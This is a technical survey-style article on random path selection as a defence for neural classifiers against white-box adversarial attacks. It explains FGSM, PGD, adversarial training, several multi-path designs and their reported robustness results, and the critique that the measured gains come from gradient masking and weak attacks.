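# Random path selection at inference as a defence against white-box attacks, and the accuracy instability it causes

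## White-box attacks and networks that can answer by many paths

Random path selection is a proposed defence for neural networks, and researchers have tried it mostly on networks that classify images. The network holds several interchangeable versions of its layers. For each query, the software picks one version of each layer at random, so the next query will probably use a different combination. The defence is meant to stop attackers from making the network mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Its designers hope that even an attacker with a complete copy of the network will struggle, because the attacker has to finish altering the image before the software picks the layers. The random choice also means that the same image can get different labels on different queries.

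### How a small change alters a label

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ (here, the pixel values of an image) and returns a score for each possible class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. The scores also depend on the classifier's weights $\theta$, a long list of numbers. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss $\ell(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the correct label $y$ gets a low score. To do this, it computes how the loss changes with each weight. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and change the pixels to increase the loss.

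The change the attacker adds is an adversarial perturbation, written $\delta$. Most work limits it by the condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, so each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, may rise or fall by at most 8. A change that small should never alter what the picture shows, so if the label changes, the network is wrong. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that real attackers seldom work under such a limit, but defend it as a necessary test because a network that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

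*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why eight steps are enough. Suppose one unit in the network multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight of average size $m$ and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so with $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 the sum grows by about $96m$, roughly 96 times the effect of switching one typical pixel value from black to full brightness. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its contributions mostly cancel.

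Goodfellow and his co-authors turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and multiplying by $\varepsilon$ gives every pixel the largest change allowed. The attack takes little compute, but it relies on the slope at the original image, and the slope may be quite different once the pixel values have changed by a few steps.

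Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the slope at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. $\Pi_{x+S}$ is projection, which moves any pixel value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the nearest allowed value. The method is called "descent" even though the attacker climbs the loss. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the allowed region. In their hardest CIFAR-10 test, Mądry and colleagues took 20 steps of two pixel units each, with $\varepsilon$ set to eight.

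### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The ideal measure would be the share it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended models, that computing this exactly is intractable in general. An attack gives only an upper bound on this share. If PGD finds no damaging perturbation for an image, one may still exist, so a poor attack makes any defence look good. The leaderboard therefore uses AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones.

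The defence that has held up best under such testing is adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each batch of training images, the inner part runs PGD against the current network, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images. Because the weights keep changing, the attack has to be rerun on every batch, so training takes several times more computation. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Their widened CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network scored 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

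Those figures are from 2017, and newer ones are available. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers all the adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. Across the 98 models in that category, the average shortfall in clean accuracy is about 12 percentage points, or 7.6 when compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture.

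A random-path network is not eligible for that ranking, because Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers. Randomness makes the standard attacks much less effective, but they think it often adds little real robustness. The label for a given image may also differ between runs, so robust accuracy is no longer quite the same quantity. The usual substitute is expected accuracy. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) defines it for a set of classifiers $f_1, \dots, f_M$ in which $f_i$ answers with probability $\alpha_i$. The expected accuracy on an attacked image is the sum of the $\alpha_i$ over the classifiers that still label it correctly. If a perturbation fools three quarters of equally likely classifiers, the expected accuracy on that image is 0.25.

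An expected robust accuracy of 50% could therefore mean that half the images are always safe, or that every image is safe half the time. The two cases are equivalent for an attacker who gets only one attempt on a random image, but very different for one who can try again.

### What the attacker knows

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks partly by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and weights, and can run PGD on it directly. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge, but can use a query-based attack, sending inputs to the live system and adjusting them based on the replies, which may include confidence scores or just the final label. Recent query-based methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute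 model, running a white-box attack on it and sending the resulting image to the real target.

Mądry's group measured how much the exact weights are worth, using their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and seven-step PGD:

| Where the attacker computed the perturbation | Accuracy of the target network |
|---|---|
| On the target network itself | 50.0% |
| On an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
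| On a copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% |

The same attack is much less effective when the attacker computes it on the wrong network, and how much less depends on how that network was trained. Random path selection is meant to exploit this drop in effectiveness. If the attacker cannot tell which path the network will use, a white-box attack on one path becomes something like a transfer attack on another.

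Security engineers distrust defences that depend on secrecy, so it is fair to ask whether random path selection is a legitimate one. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, they assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues allow a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. These conditions allow randomness drawn afresh at each query, provided the attacker knows the distribution. They exclude a single random vector added to every output, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the observed output with the expected one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) makes the same distinction. Its white-box attacker has the architecture, the weights and the defence, "but not test-time randomness (only the distribution)".

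A white-box attacker of a random-path network has every version of every layer and knows the probability of each draw. The attacker can practise the attack offline as often as time permits, for instance by averaging gradients over many simulated draws. The attacker knows everything about the network except which path it will draw next.

### Building the network

An ordinary network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. To make a multi-path network, start with such a chain and replace each layer with $n$ copies of the same shape. Each copy has its own weights, so the copies compute different things once training is under way. Then add a gate to each layer. The gate is a list of $n$ numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0 (a "one-hot" list). If $o_{ij}$ is copy $j$ of layer $i$, and $g_{ij}$ is the matching entry in the gate, the output of layer $i$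 is

$$h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} g_{ij}\, o_{ij}(h_{i-1})$$

Only one term in the sum is nonzero, so the software doesn't need to compute the others. In the simplest design, each copy has probability $1/n$ of being the open one. Setting all the gates fixes a path, one complete route from input to label. A path has the same shape as the original network and takes about as long to run.

With two layers and two copies of each, there are four paths. With $L$ layers and $n$ copies of each, there are $n^L$ paths. *Ensemble-in-One* (Cai, Ning and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small image network with 19 convolutional layers, where two copies of each layer make $2^{19}$ = 524,288 paths.

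The network's half a million paths are built from only 38 sets of layer weights, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent models, each with its own weaknesses. Each set belongs to half of the paths, so training that changes one copy of one layer changes 262,144 paths. Two paths drawn at random share an average of 9.5 of their 19 layers. The chance that they share none is 1 in 524,288, the same as the chance that they are identical.

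The number of paths alone is a poor guide to how differently they behave. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) splits a network into two large blocks and gives each block 10, 20 or 30 parallel versions. With 30 versions of each block, the network has only 900 paths. But two random draws have no block in common about 93% of the time, so in that respect its paths are much more separate than those of the 19-layer network.

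Path selection is one of several ways to add randomness to a classifier. A defender can also randomise the input, for example by transforming the image before the network processes it. Other methods randomly drop some of the network's intermediate outputs, add noise to them, or add noise to the weights on each run. These other methods normally use a single underlying network and disturb it on each run. Wang and colleagues see this as a weakness, because an attacker can switch the noise off and attack the undisturbed network as a stand-in. A multi-path network has no obvious undisturbed version to attack. Each path is a trained, working classifier, which is also why the network's designers expect to lose less clean accuracy than they would by injecting noise.

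### Three ways to deploy it

Once training is over, someone has to decide how the network will answer queries.

In random-path deployment, the software picks a path at random for every query. It computes only that path but has to keep all the copies in memory. Two runs on the same image may give different answers.

In fixed-path deployment, the operator chooses one path and uses it for every query. The operator can delete the other copies, and the same image always gets the same label. A white-box attacker knows the path, because the path is the architecture and weights of the network in use. An operator might try to keep the choice secret, but each answer reveals a little information about the path, since the same one answers every query.

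In averaged deployment, the software runs several paths on each query and combines their scores. Running ten paths takes ten times the computation of running one. The output is deterministic if the software always uses the same ten paths, but if it draws new ones at random for each query, the output still varies, though usually less than with a single path.

How much random-path deployment could gain over a fixed path depends on whether the attacker chooses the perturbation $\delta$ before or after learning which path is drawn. Let $e(p, x+\delta)$ be 1 if path $p$ mislabels the attacked image and 0 if not. An attacker who must choose $\delta$ before the draw can achieve at best the left-hand side below, while one who learns the path first can achieve the right-hand side.

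$$\max_{\delta \in S}\, \mathbb{E}_p\big[e(p, x+\delta)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\, e(p, x+\delta)\Big]$$

Suppose there are two equally likely paths, and the attacker can fool either one, but no single perturbation fools both. The attacker always succeeds if they know which path will be used, but only half the time if they don't. If one perturbation does fool both paths, the two sides of the inequality are equal and choosing the path at random gives no protection. The right-hand side is also an average over paths, so the inequality doesn't show whether one well-chosen path, or a different network trained from the start to work alone, would do better than the mixture.

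People disagree about why a multi-path network scores well under attack when it picks paths at random. Some credit the random choice itself and would keep it. Others suspect that the attack handled randomness badly and that a better one would remove most of the gain. A third group credits the training, which exposed many paths to one another's weaknesses and made each of them stronger, so that a single path can be deployed without the instability. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) covers a range of randomised defences, and in each case a deterministic version was no less robust than the random one. This does not settle the question for path selection, where the deterministic version depends on which path the operator keeps. But it does suggest testing how much of the measured robustness remains when a single path answers every query.

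## The case for drawing a new path for every query

A perturbation does damage only if it fools the path that answers the query. With random path selection, the software picks that path after the attacker submits the image, so the attacker cannot steal or work out the choice beforehand. The attacker can compute a perturbation on one path, or on many at once, and hope that it also works on the path the software draws. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*, conclude that this turns the white-box attack into a black-box one. "Transfer attack" is more exact, since the attacker still has all the weights.

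Mądry's group found that attacks became less effective when transferred between two independently trained copies of the same network, even though the group had not tried to make the copies differ. The designer of a multi-path network can choose the alternatives at each layer so that attacks transfer poorly between paths. The defence also adds little computation at run time, because each query still goes through a single path.

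A small calculation shows what the defence depends on. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely paths and the attacker runs PGD on one of them. Let $s$ be the success rate when the software happens to draw that same path, and $t$ the average success rate on the other paths. The attack then succeeds with probability

$$P = \frac{s}{N} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\,t$$

With three paths, the model uses the one the attacker targeted a third of the time, so $P$ can't fall below $s/3$ even if attacks never transfer to the other paths. $P$ depends almost entirely on $t$ when there are a million paths. An attacker can also target many paths at once, which usually lowers $s$ but raises $t$.

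Wang and colleagues ran two small experiments to explain why $t$ might be low. First, they trained several networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights, and ran the same attack on each. The networks were about equally accurate and equally easy to attack, but the successful attacks moved the images in different directions for different networks. Second, they moved images in random directions, which very rarely fooled a network. They reasoned that if successful perturbations are rare and differ between networks, an attacker must find one that works on all the versions, which is strictly harder than finding one for a single known network. The attacker doesn't need to fool every path, though, because a perturbation that fools 60% of the paths succeeds 60% of the time. Fooling a large share of the paths with one perturbation is still harder than fooling a path known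 in advance, unless the paths all fail in the same way.

### Parallel blocks with no model at the centre

Wang's group designed their defence, hierarchical random switching, to keep the paths as separate as they could. Every path has to classify well by itself, but the largest network has 30 parallel versions of each block, called channels, and so has too many paths to train one at a time.

Their solution is to train from the bottom up. To make one version of the first block, they put a temporary second block on top of it, start both from random weights and train the pair until it stops improving. They then freeze the first block's weights and discard the temporary block. After 30 rounds, they have 30 frozen versions of the first block. They place a new second block on top of these and train it while the software switches between them at random, so that it can't adapt to the peculiarities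 of any one version. Another 30 rounds produce 30 versions of the second block. The 900 paths therefore take only 60 training runs, because the number of runs grows with the sum of the versions rather than their product. A network with 30 versions of every block stores 30 times as many weights as the original.

An attacker can turn off the randomness in some defences and attack the model that remains, but random switching has no central model. Wang's group tried this attack on three noise-based defences, which randomly pruned intermediate outputs, dropped them or added noise to them. It worked about as well as averaging gradients over many random draws and took less computation. The closest equivalent against random switching is to attack a single fixed path. This did worse than an attack that let the path change from step to step, as one would expect if no path represents the others well.

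The defence was tested on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network that scored 79.17% on clean images before modification. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, PGD succeeded 51.1% of the time against the version with 30 channels per block, and a variant of PGD with a different loss succeeded 54.5% of the time. The same attacks succeeded every time against the three noise-based defences. Random path selection lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Averaging ten gradients at each step raised the attacker's success only slightly.

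These figures are hard to compare with robust accuracy because the attacks were targeted, so a perturbation that produced any wrong label other than the attacker's chosen one counted as a failure. The figures are important because Wang's group used no adversarial training. A single path, attacked directly, would presumably be as easy to fool as an ordinary network, so almost all the resistance they measured must come from choosing a new path at random for each query.

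PGD attacks failed more often when each block had more channels. Averaged over several perturbation sizes, 61.0% failed with 10 channels per block, 66.7% with 20 and 69.7% with 30, compared with 29.2% for the unmodified network. The chance of hitting exactly the right path is already 1 in 100 with 10 channels, so reducing it further can't alone explain the improvement from 10 to 30. Partial overlap may partly explain it, since two random paths share at least one block 19% of the time with 10 channels per block and under 7% of the time with 30.

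The number of switching blocks also matters. With five channels per block, dividing the same network into one, two or three blocks gives 5, 25 or 125 paths with the same number of weights. The PGD variant's success rate at 8/255 fell from 85.5% with one block to 81.2% with two and 65.9% with three, although the three-block network also lost about four points of clean accuracy.

To compare defences of different strengths, Wang's group divided the gain in failed attacks by the loss in clean accuracy. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, random switching averaged 35.4 on this score, adversarial training 7.4 and added noise 6.2. The ranking is more informative than the size of the gap, because the ratio overstates the benefit of any defence that loses almost no clean accuracy, where the divisor is close to zero.

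They also tested adversarial reprogramming, in which the attacker learns a transformation of the input that makes a network do a task it was never trained for. The attack made their unprotected CIFAR-10 network read handwritten digits with 95.07% accuracy. Random switching reduced this accuracy much more than the noise-based defences did. This adds to the case because the attacker has to find one transformation that works for a whole set of images as well as for many paths.

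### One set of filters, a million ways to normalise

Dong and colleagues found a way to get far more paths with almost no extra storage. Their paths share all their convolution filters, the weights that do most of the work in an image network, and differ only in how they rescale the numbers between layers. Most image networks do this rescaling, called normalisation, after each convolution:

$$z = \gamma\,\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

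Here $y$ is an output of the convolution, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a mean and a standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. The types of normalisation differ in where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from. Batch normalisation uses averages recorded during training, so they are constant when the network answers queries. Instance normalisation computes them from each image, separately for each of the layer's output channels. Batch normalisation therefore scales a perturbation by a fixed factor. Under instance normalisation, the perturbation also changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so it affects everything that follows differently.

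Dong and colleagues got the idea from comparing adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, each with one type of normalisation. The networks kept around 50% accuracy when attacked directly, and mostly around 70% when the adversarial images were made using a network with a different type. So they put batch and instance normalisation side by side at every normalisation layer of a single network, and randomly chose one of the two at each layer for each query. Their ResNet-18, a standard image network, has 20 such layers and therefore $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 paths.

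The training algorithm uses two paths for every batch of images:

1. Draw a path $p_a$ at random.
2. Run PGD on $p_a$ to find a perturbation for each image. For CIFAR-10 this takes ten steps with a limit of 8/255.
3. Draw another path $p$ at random.
4. Feed the perturbed images to $p$ and adjust the weights to lower its loss.

In symbols, the training solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_a,\,p}\big[\ell(\theta,\, x+\delta_{p_a},\, y;\, p)\big], \qquad \delta_{p_a} = \arg\max_{\delta \in S}\, \ell(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y;\, p_a)$$

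Ordinary adversarial training would use the same path to compute the attack and to train on it. Dong's version computes the attack on one path, $p_a$, and trains another, $p$, to classify the result correctly, which matches the situation the deployed network is supposed to face. Because the paths share their filters, each update to $p$ also changes the filters of every other path. A perturbation made for $p_a$ is usually milder for $p$, and Dong and colleagues credit this for the better clean accuracy they obtained. However, the objective almost always trains a path to withstand attacks made on other paths. It trains a path on an attack aimed exactly at that path only when the two draws coincide, which happens about one time in a million.

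On CIFAR-10, the random-path ResNet-18 scored 84.29% on clean images and 60.69% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The same network with only batch normalisation and ordinary adversarial training scored 81.84% and 52.16%. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the random network's accuracy only to 59.94%. On ImageNet, a random-path ResNet-50 kept 54.61% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 4/255, about 12 points above the next best defence in the comparison by Dong's group. These were strong results for 2022. Fixed networks have improved a great deal since, and the best CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey scores higher under AutoAttack than any that Dong's group tested.

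The gain in clean accuracy is unusual, because adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy and most random defences lower it further. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photographs in 100 classes, Dong's ResNet-18 again beat batch normalisation on both measures, scoring 56.79% against 55.81% on clean images and 35.55% against 28.71% under PGD.

Dong's group also varied the options at each layer, and the results suggest that the number of paths alone is a poor measure of the defence. Group normalisation, which computes its mean and standard deviation over groups of channels, is similar to layer normalisation, which computes them over all the channels of a layer. Switching at random between these two gave 46.67% accuracy under PGD, well below the 52.16% of a fixed network with batch normalisation. Switching between layer and batch normalisation gave 55.67%, and switching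 between instance and batch normalisation gave the best result, 60.69%. Random choice between similar options did not make up for what the network lost by using them.

Adding more normalisation options did not help either. Drawing each layer's group size from a wide range gave far more paths, but clean accuracy dropped to 61.72% and accuracy under PGD to 46.42%. A network that mixed batch, instance, group and layer normalisation failed to train and ended at 10.45%, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. The two-path training had a smaller effect than the choice of options. In a test with group normalisation only, it raised accuracy under PGD to 51.32%, from 49.57% with ordinary adversarial training.

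### Masks over an untrained network

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, make their paths by deleting weights. They start with a network whose weights are random and never change them. Instead, they give each weight a score and keep only the weights with the highest scores, which leaves a sparse subnetwork. A search then adjusts the scores so that the subnetwork classifies attacked images correctly:

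$$\min_m \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(\hat m \odot \theta,\; x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat m\|_0 \le k$$

The random weights are $\theta$ and the scores are $m$. The mask $\hat m$ has a 1 for each of the $k$ highest scores and a 0 everywhere else, $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the weights entry by entry, and $\|\hat m\|_0$ is the number of ones in the mask. The problem has the same structure as adversarial training, except that the outer part chooses which weights to keep instead of changing their values. Turning scores into zeros and ones gives no useful gradient, so the method skips that step when it passes the gradient back to the scores.

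Such a subnetwork is not quite untrained, since on CIFAR-10 the search runs seven-step PGD throughout. Still, a subnetwork with 20% of the weights of a random ResNet-18 came surprisingly close to the adversarially trained full network, within about two and a half points both on clean images and under attack.

Fu's group ran the search six times on the same random network, keeping between 5% and 30% of the weights, and found that attacks on one subnetwork worked poorly on the others. Their defence, Random RST Switch (R2S), draws one of the six for each query. All six use the same stored weights, and the group estimates that the masks add only about 3% to the storage. With $N = 6$ in the formula above, an attacker who picks a subnetwork at random has a one-in-six chance of matching the one that answers the query.

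Fu's and Dong's groups both tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with similar networks, a ResNet-18 and the wider, deeper WideResNet-32, so their results can be compared. The fixed networks in the table are adversarially trained, and all figures are percentages.

| Tested by | Network | Deployment | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Fixed | 81.73 | 50.19 | 46.39 |
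| | | Random, 6 masks | 77.49 | 63.93 | 51.92 |
| | WideResNet-32 | Fixed | 85.93 | 52.27 | 49.66 |
| | | Random, 6 masks | 81.87 | 67.55 | 56.06 |
| Dong and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Fixed | 81.84 | 52.16 | 47.69 |
| | | Random, 2 options per layer | 84.29 | 60.69 | 65.61 |
| | WideResNet-32 | Fixed | 85.27 | 55.06 | 52.24 |
| | | Random, 2 options per layer | 86.46 | 63.34 | 67.88 |

Random switching is more accurate than the fixed network in every comparison under attack, but the margin depends heavily on the attack. For Fu's ResNet-18, it is 13.7 points under PGD and 5.5 under AutoAttack. For Dong's, it is 8.5 points under PGD and 17.9 under AutoAttack. Dong's margin is larger under AutoAttack because the random network was more accurate there than under PGD, which is odd, since AutoAttack is a set of attacks that normally lowers accuracy further.

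Fu's group also designed two attacks that use all six subnetworks, one by averaging their gradients and the other by attacking their averaged prediction. These left the ResNet-18 with 57.59% and 59.05% accuracy respectively. Both lowered accuracy more than ordinary PGD did, but the random network was still at least 7 points more accurate than the fixed network was under PGD. Because there are only six subnetworks, the attacker can include all of them at each step, which makes this a fairer test than the same attack on a million paths, where ten or twenty samples would cover almost none of them. Oddly, AutoAttack lowered accuracy more than either attack, though it was not designed for this defence.

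The random weights are not essential. When Fu and colleagues searched for masks in an adversarially trained network instead and switched between those, robust accuracy under PGD rose by a further 0.84 points and clean accuracy by 1.58. The advantage of an untrained network is that one set of random weights can serve several tasks, each with its own masks, but masks taken from a network trained on one task did worse on another.

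### Random precision

The paths can even share the same weights and differ only in numerical precision. Engineers often quantise a network, rounding its numbers to fewer bits to save memory and energy. An 8-bit number can take 256 values, and a 4-bit number only 16. Rounding can return an attacked value to the same level as the clean one, and it can push other values across a boundary the attacker did not plan for. A perturbation tuned to one precision may therefore fail at another.

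*Double-Win Quant* (2021), by a team that also included Fu and Yu, builds a defence on this. The team quantised an adversarially trained network to several precisions and found that attacks transferred poorly between them. They then drew the precision at random when answering queries, and also during training to reduce transfer further. They report that the quantised networks were much more robust than the full-precision originals across several attacks, models and datasets.

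Unlike the other designs, this one might make a network both more robust and more efficient, because answering some queries in low precision can take less compute than running the original network. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) applies the same idea to hardware, with a chip design for small connected devices that supports random switching between precisions.

Random precision looks less impressive in a comparison by Dong's group, whose own method competes with it. On CIFAR-10, they list its accuracy as 53.96% under PGD and 53.30% under AutoAttack, against 55.06% and 52.24% for their own fixed WideResNet-32. It did better on ImageNet, where it reached 42.72% and came second to their method. These results suggest that random precision does not always improve robustness, but a competitor's table is a poor basis for dismissing a defence, particularly when the training recipes may differ.

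More recently, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on speech recognition in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*. They switch between three number formats that current hardware already supports: ordinary 32-bit numbers and two 16-bit formats that divide their bits differently between range and precision. They avoid the coarser integer rounding used for images because they expect it to hurt transcription. Their method needs no retraining, and it left most models' error rates on ordinary speech almost unchanged.

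The attacker in the experiments adds faint noise to a recording so that the system transcribes a sentence the attacker chose. In one typical case, attacks computed in the 32-bit format produced the exact sentence every time in that format, 72% of the time in one 16-bit format and 17% of the time in the other. Drawing the format at random lowered the success rate to 61%, close to the average of the three rates. This figure overstates the defence's effect, because a single wrong word counts as a failed attack, and under random draws the output differed from the attacker's sentence by only about 11% of its words.

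Pizarro and colleagues then let the attacker optimise one perturbation against all three formats together. Every attack succeeded, with only slightly more noise. For the three German-language models they tested this way, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from between 19 and 20 decibels to between 17 and 19. So an attacker who knew the defence could find a single perturbation that fooled all the paths, and hiding the draw gives no protection against such a perturbation, however unpredictable the draw is. This does not refute the image results, because it concerns one defence with three paths in a different field, and those paths weren't trained to resist each other's attacks. But the same system had looked well protected when tested with the weaker attack.

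### Making the paths disagree

Newer work focuses more on how the alternatives differ than on how many there are. *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* (2023) uses a method related to path selection in which some of the weights are random. Training adjusts the distribution of these weights within limits derived from how much they bias the predictions and how similar they leave the gradients. The paper reports robust accuracy about 16% to 17% above its baseline under 20-step PGD.

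Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, put a random set of four small filters in front of an ImageNet classifier whose own weights they leave alone. Each filter slightly alters the image before the classifier sees it, so a path is one filter followed by the classifier. The filters are tiny, and the pair report that they add about 0.4 milliseconds per image. Their explanation for the failure of many earlier random defences is that the gradients of the different versions point the same way, which lets an attacker average them and recover a direction that works for all. They measure this with the squared cosine of the angle between two gradients:

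$$\cos^2 \phi_{ij} = \frac{(g_i \cdot g_j)^2}{\|g_i\|_2^2\;\|g_j\|_2^2}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image when the image passes through filter $i$, $\|g_i\|_2$ is its length, and $\phi_{ij}$ is the angle between $g_i$ and $g_j$. The measure is 1 when the two gradients lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. Computing it exactly for every pair during training would take a lot of computation, so Guesmi and Shafique use random probes. They pick a random direction in the output, compute how the image would have to change to move the output that way, and penalise pairs of filters for which these changes are similar. One penalty applies this to the filters alone and another to the filter and classifier together. Two further loss terms keep clean accuracy up and train each filter against PGD attacks on the bare classifier.

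Removing the penalties shows how much the defence depends on them. The test used a ResNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and the stronger attacker averaged gradients over the random choice of path.

| Training of the four filters | Accuracy when the attacker ignores the filters | Accuracy under averaged-gradient PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for similar gradients | 75.66% | 3.70% |
| Penalty on the filters alone | 77.21% | 39.80% |
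| Penalty on filter and classifier together | 76.43% | 47.61% |
| Both penalties | 76.19% | 53.78% |

All four versions look equally good against an attacker who ignores the defence. Without the penalties, an attacker who accounts for it succeeds almost every time. This is strong evidence that random choice can protect a network when its alternatives have different weaknesses, and that randomness alone does not. The best measured accuracy, 53.78%, is also plausible. It is below the 63% or so that would remain if an attacker always beat one filter and never the others, which is three quarters of the clean accuracy of 84.66%.

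Guesmi and Shafique give more prominence to a higher figure, 60.19%, which they obtained with an attack that replaces the filters' true gradients with an approximation. This technique is meant for components that have no usable gradient. Their filters have usable gradients, so the approximation only weakens the attack. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate, and it drops slightly further, to 50.12%, under AutoAttack with averaged gradients.

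Some large networks contain alternative routes but don't choose among them at random. In a mixture-of-experts network, a router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In its usual form, this routing hides nothing from a white-box attacker, who can compute the router's choice. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) treats the routing as a liability, because one weak expert exposes the whole model whenever the router picks it. It therefore trains the experts individually to withstand attack. *Divided We Fall* (2025) runs every expert on every query and combines the results with weights that depend on the input. This is a form of averaged deployment, and its computation grows roughly in line with the number of experts. Drawing a single path avoids that extra computation.

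## The case that the measured gain comes from weak attacks

Critics accept that PGD often fails against random networks, but they attribute this to a poor search for perturbations. PGD follows a gradient, and if the network changes on every run, the gradient measured on one run is partly noise and leads to a poor perturbation. A better one may still exist within the same limit. An attacker who knows how the software draws its random numbers can look for a perturbation that works across most of the draws. If the search succeeds, the robust accuracy measured earlier was mostly the result of a poorly run attack.

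The critics based this case on defences that randomise the input, or the outputs inside a single network. How far it applies to random paths is a separate question, and the critics have been fairly careful about it.

### Gradient masking

A defence causes gradient masking if it leaves the attacker without useful gradients but does not remove the inputs that fool the model. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, and describe three causes. Some defences include a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Others chain so many computations together that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. Random defences give a different gradient on every run, so a single run gives an unreliable estimate of the true gradient.

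They also list five symptoms that suggest masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the perturbation.
- Random guessing finds damaging perturbations where the gradient attack found none.
- A larger perturbation limit does not raise the success rate.

None of these should happen if the white-box attack is working properly. For example, a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, and an attacker with no limit on the perturbation could replace the whole image. Dong's group found a related anomaly in the random-path networks it tested, which were more accurate under AutoAttack than under plain PGD.

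The absence of these symptoms is weaker evidence than their presence. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the checklist as a sufficient test. They argue that it misses some cases of gradient masking, and that defences which inject noise into the network often owe most of their apparent robustness to masked gradients.

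### Averaging over the draws

The standard remedy is to attack the average over all the draws. For a multi-path network, the attacker wants a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the expected loss large:

$$J(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_p\big[\ell(\theta, x+\delta, y;\, p)\big]$$

The software draws the path $p$ without looking at the image, so the probabilities don't depend on $\delta$, and the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

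$$\nabla_\delta J(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_p\big[\nabla_\delta\, \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y;\, p)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_\delta\, \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y;\, p_j)$$

The attacker simulates the draws $p_1, \dots, p_m$ offline. The averaged-gradient attack is PGD with the gradient averaged over these draws in place of the single gradient, and with new draws at every step. It is called expectation over transformation (EOT) because it was first used against random transformations of the input. With $m = 1$ it is ordinary PGD against a random network. Larger values of $m$ require more computation.

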